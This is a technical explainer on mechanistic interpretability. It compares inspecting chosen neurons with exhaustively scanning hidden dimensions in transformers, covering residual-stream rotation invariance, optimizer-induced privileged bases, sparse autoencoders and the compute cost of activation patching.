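# Inspecting chosen neurons versus scanning every hidden dimension to locate computation in a transformer

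## The parts of a transformer and the ways to search them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Training sets the numbers that produce these scores, often billions of them, and no engineer decides what any single one is for. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what they do after training. Much of it tries to locate the parts of the network responsible for a particular behavior, such as making a verb agree with its subject or supplying the capital of a country.

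Researchers look for those parts in two ways. In a targeted analysis, they study a few parts that they chose beforehand or that a selection method picked out. In an exhaustive scan, they measure every part of a given kind in every layer. How the two compare depends on what counts as a part and how many parts the model has.

### One token's path through a layer

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small and has the standard layout. Suppose its input is "The secretaries near the cars", from a subject-verb agreement test used in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A correct continuation is "have". The model first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. (Most newer models add position information later, in the attention computation.)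 The vector at "cars" then passes through 12 layers, each of which adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and each of its 768 coordinates is a hidden dimension.

A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). If $x_t$ is the stream at token position $t$ when it enters the layer, then

$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{h,t}, \qquad x_t^{\text{next}} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + m\big(N(x_t^{\text{mid}})\big)$$

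where $a_{h,t}$ is the output of attention head $h$, $m$ is the MLP block and $N$ is a normalisation step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, give the same two equations without $N$, as many interpretability papers do. Real models have it. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card, for instance, describes a root-mean-square normalisation before each block, in the same place as in GPT-2: the block receives a copy of the stream divided by the typical size of its coordinates, while the stream itself continues unscaled. One consequence is that a change to a single very large hidden dimension also rescales all the others in the next block's input.

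The attention heads are the only parts that move information between token positions. Each head computes a weight $A_h(t,u)$ for every position $u$ up to the current one, by comparing a query vector from position $t$ with a key vector from position $u$. A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. The head then adds to the stream

$$a_{h,t} = \sum_{u \le t} A_h(t,u)\, N(x_u)\, W_V^h\, W_O^h$$

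Here $W_V^h$ shrinks the 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O^h$ expands them back to 768. In this way, a head with a large weight on "secretaries" could carry the information that the subject is plural to the position of "cars", where the model scores the verb.

The MLP block works on each position separately. In GPT-2 small it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to 768. A neuron is one of those 3,072 units, and researchers measure it after the nonlinearity and before the projection back. If $z$ is the normalised stream, the block's output is a sum over neurons:

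$$m(z) = \sum_j s_j\, v_j, \qquad s_j = \sigma(k_j \cdot z)$$

The number $s_j$ is the neuron's activation. It depends on how well the stream matches the neuron's input weights $k_j$, and it sets how much of the fixed vector $v_j$ the neuron adds to the stream. Many newer models use a gated version, which *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) writes for each neuron as $\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot z)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot z)\,w_{\text{out}}$, with $\text{Swish}(y) = y/(1+e^{-y})$. The second factor can be strongly negative, so a gated neuron can move the stream in the direction of $w_{\text{out}}$ or in the opposite direction.

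Each block only adds to the stream, so the stream after the last layer equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and neurons. Researchers can therefore ask how much each head or neuron contributed. The contributions are not independent, though, because later blocks compute theirs from a stream that earlier blocks have changed.

### Two things that go by the name of neuron

Papers differ in what they call a neuron. Gerstner and Schütze use the word for "a hidden dimension inside the MLP layer", which is the unit just described. Arora and colleagues also work with MLP neurons, but they compare what they call the neuron basis at several places in the model, including the residual stream, where a "neuron" is a coordinate of the stream. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) extends the word to "Attention neurons" and to units in the two input projections of a gated MLP. From here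 on, "neuron" means only the MLP unit, and a coordinate of the residual stream is called a hidden dimension.

Confusing neurons with hidden dimensions leads to misreadings. Neuron 500 of layer 3 has no particular connection to neuron 500 of layer 4, since each has its own weights, but hidden dimension 500 is the same coordinate in every layer, and every head and neuron can add to it. The nonlinearity also acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture favours. It is less clear whether individual hidden dimensions are privileged in this way. In either case, a model may store more features than it has coordinates, as overlapping directions (superposition).

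### What "sparse" and "dense" leave out

A search involves three separate decisions: which kind of unit to measure, how much of the network to cover, and how many units to keep in the result. People use "sparse" and "dense" to describe all three, but the terms also have other uses. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents activations using a few active features from a large dictionary.

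In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) searched every neuron in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, for those whose activity indicates a false answer. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong. Then they fitted a classifier to the measured contributions of all 348,160 neurons, with an L1 penalty, which drives most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero. Nine neurons kept a non-zero weight on general trivia questions, eight on biomedical questions, and four on a set of web search questions. The paper contrasts this "sparse" fit with a "dense" one, which also starts from every neuron but uses a penalty that spreads the weight over many of them.

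An equally complete search can produce a very long list. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) studies models in which each MLP block consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. One of these models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 40 layers, each with 256 routed experts of 512 neurons, for a total of 5,242,880 routed neurons. The researchers scored all of these neurons on text from a given domain, such as medicine or code. At one setting, they kept the top 6.25% in each layer, which is 8,192 neurons per layer and 327,680 in total.

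The counts of nine neurons for false answers and 327,680 for medicine depend partly on the search settings, so they don't establish how many neurons each involves. Zhou and colleagues fixed their percentage in advance, and the number of neurons that survive an L1 penalty depends on how strong the penalty is.

A scan is exhaustive only for the kinds of unit it includes. Zhou and colleagues' ranking leaves out any experts that run on every token, and neither they nor Cavus and colleagues rank attention heads. A scan can also count a neuron separately at each token position. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two separate items in a circuit (a small part of the network's computation that is supposed to produce a given behaviour), so a ten-token prompt gives ten times as many candidates as counting each neuron once.

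### How many units there are

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads, 768 hidden dimensions and 3,072 neurons. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads, 4,096 hidden dimensions and 14,336 neurons. The table's figures for Gemma 3 4B come from Cavus and colleagues. The table also includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent open mixture-of-experts model whose configuration appears in the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

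| Model | Unit | Arithmetic | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Attention heads | 12 layers × 12 | 144 |
| GPT-2 small | Hidden dimensions | 12 layers × 768 | 9,216 |
| GPT-2 small | Neurons | 12 layers × 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 34 layers × 10,240 | 348,160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention heads | 32 layers × 32 | 1,024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden dimensions | 32 layers × 4,096 | 131,072 |
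| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | 32 layers × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attention heads | 43 layers × 64 | 2,752 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hidden dimensions | 43 layers × 4 streams × 4,096 | 704,512 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Neurons | 43 layers × 257 experts × 2,048 | 22,632,448 |

The table counts each hidden dimension once per layer because its value changes from layer to layer. Other ways of counting are equally legitimate. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) sets one hidden dimension to zero in every layer at once, which treats that dimension as a single unit across all layers. Counted this way, Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 units to test instead of 131,072.

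DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about 19 times as many heads as GPT-2 small and about 614 times as many neurons. A researcher can still look at every head in a large model, but doing the same for every neuron takes far more work, especially if each one needs its own experiment.

In the DeepSeek rows, the head count assumes that the first two layers, which use a simpler form of attention, have 64 heads like the other 41. The neuron count includes one shared expert per layer, which runs on every token, and 256 routed experts, six of which run for each token. A single token activates 43 × 7 × 2,048 = 616,448 neurons, about 2.7% of the total, and the rest have no activation on that token. In the first three layers, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the routed experts, so a scan over text with too few distinct tokens could miss some neurons completely.

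Routing also complicates comparisons between inputs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out that the two texts of a matched pair may go to different experts, which leaves no common set of neurons to compare. The output of the whole block is still added to the stream, as in an ordinary model. To score neurons in a model with routing, Zhou and colleagues multiply each neuron's contribution by the weight the router gives its expert, and they set that weight to zero when the router does not select the expert.

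DeepSeek-V4-Flash also departs from the simple layer equation. It carries four parallel residual streams, which form a matrix $X$ with four rows of 4,096 numbers, and each block $F$ updates them by

$$X^{\text{next}} = B X + C\, F(A X)$$

The small matrix $A$ combines the four streams into one input for the block, $C$ distributes the block's output over the four, and $B$ mixes the old streams with one another. With four streams, "hidden dimension 500" refers to four numbers instead of one. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined the model at 86 points, before or after attention and MLP in each of the 43 layers, and describes the mixing as near-identity. If so, the older picture of a stream that blocks only add to would still be a fair approximation.

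### Reading a unit and intervening on it

Researchers can gather evidence about any unit by reading its activity or by intervening on it. Reading means recording the activity and testing what it predicts. For example, a researcher might record one neuron on thousands of sentences and check whether its activation separates plural subjects from singular ones. Intervening means altering the activity and observing what changes. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or its average. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from another run. A researcher might save the neuron's activation on "The secretary near the cars" and insert it into the run on "The secretaries near the cars". If the model's preference then shifts from "have" towards "has", the neuron affects the choice of verb.

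Testing what a unit predicts and testing what happens when it is removed can give quite different impressions of the same unit. The nine trivia neurons that Cavus and colleagues found separate false answers from true ones fairly well, scoring 0.811 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet setting those neurons to zero lowered the share of correct answers only from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons from the same layers were set to zero. Conversely, a unit with the same value on every input predicts nothing about the input, but later layers may depend on that value, so removing it may do great damage.

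Zhang and colleagues instead divide the field by purpose, into methods for localizing a behaviour and methods for steering the model. Their localizing methods include probing, which only reads activations, and causal attribution, which intervenes on the model.

Attribution scores use gradients to estimate what an intervention would do without carrying it out. Since a real intervention usually takes a fresh run of the model, researchers often score everything and intervene on only a few units. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses attribution scores to form a pool of 1,024 candidate neurons and then applies causal tests. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, 18 neurons remained in the final circuit, all of them among the 35 with the highest scores. This suggests that the scores are useful, but tests confined to the pool could not have found a neuron that the scores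 had missed.

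## Why some coordinates carry meaning and others may not

A scan that singles out hidden dimension 500 is useful only if coordinate 500 is a sensible thing to measure, and in many transformers it may not be. Anyone with the weights can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust the surrounding matrices, and get a model with exactly the same outputs in which coordinate 500 is a mixture of the old coordinates. Neurons can't be rotated this way without changing the outputs. The rotation argument implies that single coordinates of the residual stream should have no special significance. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) started from that argument and investigated why some coordinates stand out in trained models anyway.

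### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation multiplies a vector $x$ of $d$ coordinates by a $d \times d$ matrix $Q$ for which $QQ^\top$ is the identity. It preserves the vector's length, and multiplying by $Q^\top$ undoes it. (Reflections satisfy the same condition, and the argument covers them too.)

The normalisation step is the one obstacle. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which computes

$$N(x) = \frac{x}{r(x)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma), \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}$$

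usually with a tiny constant under the root. The learned scales $\gamma$ treat each coordinate differently, which would spoil a rotation. But the matrix $W$ that reads the normalised stream comes immediately afterwards, and $N(x)W$ equals $\frac{x}{r(x)}$ times $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$. So one can store $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$ in place of $W$ and set all the scales to one. The remaining normalisation only divides $x$ by a number that depends on its length, so $N(xQ) = N(x)Q$.

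The rest of the argument follows one token through the model:

1. Multiply the token embeddings by $Q$, along with the position vectors if the model has them. The stream now starts as $xQ$ instead of $x$.
2. The first block receives $N(x)Q$. Replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $Q^\top W$. Since $N(x)Q\,Q^\top W = N(x)W$, the queries, keys, values and neuron inputs are the same numbers as before.
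3. The attention weights and neuron activations are therefore the same too. Replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream with $WQ$, so that the block adds its old output multiplied by $Q$.
4. The stream is now the old stream multiplied by $Q$, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for each later block.
5. The final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the vocabulary, also reads from the stream. Replace it with $Q^\top$ times itself, and the scores come out unchanged.

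*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem and proves it in much the same way. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must share the same $Q$, because all the blocks add to one stream. The number of coordinates can also change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that a rectangular $Q$ can give a model with a wider stream and the same function.

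The invariance also holds in practice. Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model of about 200 million parameters and found that its loss changed much less than it varies between random seeds. Engineers use this invariance to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that most of the signal falls on some of the coordinates, then delete the others. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to spread out unusually large values, so that 4-bit numbers can represent the activations.

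GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them before rescaling. This removes the part of the stream along the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so only rotations that preserve or exactly reverse that direction leave the function unchanged. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by building the subtraction into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream, so that the average is already zero when the stream reaches the normalisation. LayerNorm then does the same thing as RMSNorm, and any rotation leaves the function unchanged.

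Some architectures normalise a block's output before adding it to the residual stream. If this normalisation has learned scales, no matrix sits between it and the addition to absorb them. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a general rotation of the stream then changes the function the model computes.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if an RMSNorm model's scales are distinct and left in place, the only coordinate changes that preserve its function are reorderings and sign flips. Coordinate 17 in one copy of a model could therefore be minus coordinate 203 in an equivalent copy. Sweeney checked the stored scales of five public models and found no two coordinates with identical scales in every layer, so the coordinates are distinguishable from the stored weights. But folding the scales into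 the next matrices does not change the outputs, so this difference reflects how the model is written down more than what it computes.

### A two-coordinate example

Suppose the stream has only two coordinates. The first records how strongly the text so far indicates a plural subject, and the second how strongly it indicates the past tense. A turn of 45 degrees is

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

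A plural signal of strength 2 is $(2, 0)$ before the rotation and about $(1.41, 1.41)$ after it, so the feature moves from one coordinate to an equal spread over two. A neuron that detects plurals has input weights $(1, 0)$ in the original model and about $(0.71, 0.71)$ in the rotated one, so its input is 2 in both.

The difference appears when a researcher intervenes on one coordinate. For a text with a plural signal of 2 and a past-tense signal of 3, the stream is $(2, 3)$ in the original model and about $(-0.71, 3.54)$ in the rotated one. Setting the first coordinate to zero in the original model removes the plural signal and leaves the tense signal at 3. In the rotated model, it leaves $(0, 3.54)$, and the plural and tense detectors both read 2.5, ignoring normalisation. The same ablation therefore deletes the plural signal in one model and strengthens it in the other, although the two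 models behaved identically beforehand. Removing the plural direction instead of a coordinate would have the same effect in both models.

With 768 coordinates, a random rotation spreads each feature much more thinly. A typical coordinate receives about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 3.6%, of the feature's length.

### Neurons and attention heads

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that the rotation of the residual stream cancels before the nonlinearity. Each neuron therefore has the same activation in the original and rotated models. If a scan finds that neuron 500 of layer 3 tracks plural subjects, it would find the same thing after any rotation.

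Rotating the neurons themselves changes what the network computes. It would mean rotating the inputs to the nonlinearity, applying the nonlinearity, and rotating back. For example, if two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$ and the nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the correct activations are $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives $(1.41, 0)$. ReLU leaves these values unchanged, and rotating them back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

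Some changes to a transformer's weights leave its behavior the same. Two neurons in the same layer can swap places if their weights move with them, so the numbering is arbitrary. One can also double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output vector. GPT-2's smoother nonlinearity doesn't allow that exactly, but gated neurons allow something similar, because one can multiply $w_{\text{in}}$ by any nonzero number and divide $w_{\text{out}}$ by it. If that number is minus one, the neuron's activation changes sign on every input but the model's output stays the same, so a negative activation in a gated neuron can't be interpreted without the direction of $w_{\text{out}}$. None of these changes mixes one neuron with another, which is why the neurons form a privileged basis.

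Attention heads are a mixed case. A head's contribution to the stream stays the same if we insert any invertible $64 \times 64$ matrix $R$ and its inverse between the two value matrices:

$$a_{h,t} = \sum_{u \le t} A_h(t,u)\, N(x_u)\, W_V^h\, R\, R^{-1}\, W_O^h$$

The attention weight $A_h(t,u)$ for each pair of positions is a single number that multiplies all 64 value coordinates, so mixing those coordinates and unmixing them later does not change the result. *DartQuant* (2025) uses this freedom to compress models by absorbing a rotation into the value matrix. The 64 coordinates inside a head are therefore at least as arbitrary as the hidden dimensions.

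Coordinates from two different heads can't be mixed, because each head averages over earlier positions with its own weights. A coordinate that was half from head 3 and half from head 5 would need two averages at once. So it makes sense to ablate or patch a whole head, but not a single value coordinate within it, unless there is another reason to think training has made that coordinate special.

### How training favours some coordinates anyway

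The rotation argument shows that many equivalent models exist, but not which of them training will produce. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, features would point in random directions and no coordinate would stand out. But Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers, certain hidden dimensions reached values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in their smaller model. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 hidden dimensions passed the threshold they set at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

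They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. For the coordinates $x_i$ of one token's vector, with average $\mu$,

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2\right)^2}$$

The coordinates of a vector in a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. "Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" reports that a model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 when the same activations were randomly rotated. A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't prove that there isn't one.

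To find the cause, they then replaced LayerNorm with a version that has a single scale and no subtraction, but the kurtosis stayed as high as before or rose slightly. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they trained two models with fixed random rotations. One model used the same rotation for every read from and write to the stream, while the other used an independent rotation for each. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, and the stream had a kurtosis of about 3 in both. But in the model with the shared rotation, the large values reappeared in the coordinates where the layers computed. With independent rotations, the large values nearly vanished, so they seem to build up when many layers work in the same coordinates.

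That left Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, as the cause they most suspected. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the weights, training, and rotating back gives the same model as training without the rotation. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Because it does this separately for each weight, the result depends on the coordinates used to store the weights. Elhage and colleagues said they had not proved that Adam was responsible.

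In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer Language Model Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained two copies of a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, one with Adam and one with gradient descent plus momentum, which is also unaffected by rotating the coordinates. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. The gradient descent model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which makes this comparison hard to run on large models.

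Other optimizers make larger tests practical. SOAP, for example, applies Adam in a rotated set of coordinates that it derives from the gradients. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compared Adam and SOAP on a 125-million-parameter model. Kurtosis was 61.4 with Adam and 5.1 with SOAP. These numbers aren't comparable with the others here, because their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's size over many inputs and has a minimum of 1.

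He and colleagues also found that the architecture matters. At 7 billion parameters, a standard model trained with Adam exceeded 600 on their measure, while a redesigned one without the usual normalisation layers stayed below 10. The standard design produced large values even when its normalisation had no learned scales and so treated all coordinates alike. They suggest that the extreme values come from an interaction between normalisation and Adam.

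Part of their explanation is an identity. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of $d$ coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d \cdot \mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \ne j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha, \beta} (XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right-hand side grows when different inputs get similar vectors. The left-hand side must then grow too, either because activity concentrates in a few coordinates (the first term) or because the coordinates become more correlated with one another (the second). *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam pushes the growth into the first term, while SOAP can shift it to the second. That work concerns image compression, and He and colleagues say their version of the argument isn't fully rigorous, so I would treat this mechanism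 as plausible but not established.

The largest comparison comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, some with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts the update to a weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
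|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, one scale per normalisation, and an added projection at the embeddings | 0.04 |

Using Adam for the embeddings alone restored most of the effect, but removing Adam entirely still left a kurtosis far above normal, so Adam doesn't fully explain the effect at this scale. The model in the last row averaged 41.4 over ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the Adam model, which suggests that a model doesn't need the large coordinates to perform well. Evidence from other settings is more mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models optimized with Adam and Muon on eight tasks and found lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four, slightly higher on two, and almost no difference on the other two.

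These experiments all measure size, so they show that ordinary training makes some hidden dimensions much larger than others, but not whether a large coordinate stands for a concept or whether the remaining coordinates mean anything individually. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features line up with the large coordinates, but they don't present it.

### Models that use different coordinates for the same job

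In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) tested whether the choice of coordinates affects how well a model works. Oskin trained models with the same layout as GPT-2 small and about 125 million parameters, inserting a fixed rotation after the sixth of the twelve layers before training. The 25 runs used 13 rotations. Eight mixed all the coordinates, and the other five only reordered coordinates and changed signs.

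The 25 runs performed about as well as ordinary models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they scored between 0.226 and 0.287 and averaged 0.263, compared with an average of 0.266 for ordinary models. On BLiMP, a grammar test, they scored between 0.788 and 0.810, compared with 0.800 to 0.808 for ordinary models.

In these runs, Oskin also added a training penalty that pushed the first six layers to keep their content at right angles to the directions that determine the next token, and the last six to point towards the answer. The 25 runs therefore show only that the choice of rotation makes little difference under that penalty. Elhage and colleagues trained their two rotated models without such a penalty, and these also matched their baseline, so the two studies support each other on this narrower point.

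A second experiment used ordinary models, without the rotation or the penalty. Oskin took two models that differed only in their random seed, aligned them by the directions they use to score the vocabulary, and compared the intermediate directions that represented concepts. The directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average. Unrelated directions would be 91.4 degrees apart, and repeated measurements within one model differed by about 20 degrees. The two models had learned to do the same job using unrelated intermediate directions.

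If that holds generally, a list of hidden dimensions found in one model is useless for another model trained separately. Sweeney's results on larger models are consistent with this. Between separate training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, no reordering of the coordinates with sign changes matched the residual streams as a whole, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable partner. Models fine-tuned from the same base largely kept the original numbering, so a dimension found in a base model is a reasonable place to look in its fine-tuned versions.

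The direction that represents a concept also changes between layers of a single model. Oskin found that the directions for a whole set of concepts rotated together by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. A concept that lies mostly along hidden dimension 500 in layer 3 may lie mostly along other dimensions by layer 6. This makes it harder to interpret any experiment that removes one coordinate from every layer at once.

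Oskin could even choose the directions in advance. In seven of eight runs, the first half of the model adopted a randomly drawn set of axes that the training objective favoured. This raised perplexity from 19.1 to 19.5 (lower is better).

These findings come from a single author working with one small architecture and one training corpus. The comparison across seeds uses two models, and the averages leave out failed runs. Only five of the nine ordinary models trained successfully. Oskin says it is an open question whether the results hold at larger scale. I find the basic claim believable, mostly because the rotation argument predicts it and the earlier experiments agree with it, but I am less confident in the exact angles.

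These results are compatible with the evidence about Adam, the optimizer Oskin's models also used. Training can make a few dozen coordinates unusually large while most of the model's content lies along directions that differ between seeds.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons avoid the rotation problem but not superposition, in which a model stores features as overlapping directions. Superposition works as long as few of those features are active at the same time.

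Two coordinates can hold three features this way, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

When only the first feature is active, the vector is $(1, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the original features exactly. When the first two features are active together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the output still shows which features are present, but at half their true strength. If such combinations are rare, the model gains a third feature with little added error on average.

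The three features can't each have their own axis in two dimensions, however the coordinates are rotated. Similarly, if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several, so a search for "the plural neuron" may find one that also responds to something unrelated.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features directly. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

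$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f$ has many more entries than $x$. In the basic version, training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term asks for an accurate copy of the activation, and the second asks for a copy that uses few features. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then the direction of one feature. A rotation of the stream changes neither term, provided that the SAE's matrices rotate with it. So an SAE can work on the residual stream without assuming that the hidden dimensions mean anything, and it can also be applied to neurons.

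One drawback is reconstruction error. The copy $\hat{x}$ is never exact, and the model usually predicts text somewhat worse when it runs on the copy instead of the original. Whatever the model was doing with the missing part, $x - \hat{x}$, doesn't appear in any feature, so a search through all the features can still miss it.

Another complication is feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of different sizes on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A smaller SAE had one feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a larger one had three. Neither is wrong, so the number of features involved in a behaviour depends partly on how large an SAE the researcher trained, whereas the number of neurons in a model is fixed.

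SAEs also have to be trained, usually one for each layer. For the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE with 16 features per hidden dimension has 65,536 features and about 537 million weights. Training one for each of the 32 layers produces about 17 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself has, and about 2.1 million features to search, compared with 458,752 neurons. The extra training and searching are harder to justify if, as Arora and colleagues report, circuits made of ordinary neurons can be about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features.

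## What it costs to test every unit, and what the tests miss

Listing every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is easy, but testing them by intervention means running the model again for each one. Activation patching is the most common test. Estimates can be made with much less compute, but both they and patching can miss important units.

### Patching one unit at a time

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". To test one neuron, a researcher runs the model three times:

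1. Run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean prompt) and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted prompt) and record its scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the neuron's activation with the one saved in step 1 and let the later layers compute as usual.

If $D$ is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", the effect of the patch is

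$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. For example, if $D$ is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and −2 after the patch, the effect is 2/8, or 0.25.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, patch in the opposite direction, running the model on the clean prompt and inserting an activation from the corrupted one. The direction matters when the answer depends on two heads. If either head alone can produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect on it. When the answer requires both heads, only corrupting one changes it.

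Steps 1 and 2 happen once for each pair of prompts, and step 3 happens once for every unit at every token position. For a 20-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, the number of patched runs is:

| Unit | Number per position | Runs for 20 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual vector, once per layer | 32 | 640 |
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Hidden dimensions | 131,072 | 2,621,440 |
| Neurons | 458,752 | 9,175,040 |

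At 100 runs per second, testing the neurons would take about 25 hours for one pair of prompts. One pair rarely represents a whole behavior. One task that Kramár and colleagues studied has 120 pairs, and testing the neurons on all of them would take about four months. Not recomputing the layers before the patch can save roughly half the work, but longer prompts and larger models quickly cancel out the saving. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position.

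### Searching from coarse to fine

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by starting with large parts of the network. They first patch the whole residual vector at each layer and position, then the attention and MLP blocks where the effect is strong, and finally the heads and neurons inside those blocks. If the first stage narrows the search to ten combinations of layer and position in Llama 3.1 8B, testing all the heads and neurons there brings the total to 640 + 10 × (32 + 14,336) = 144,320 runs, or about 1.6% of the full neuron scan.

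Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known search of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts, using a version of patching they called causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the clean residual vector at one layer and position at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

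Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. This strong effect means that the information is in the residual stream by layer 15, but any earlier layer could have put it there. So Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

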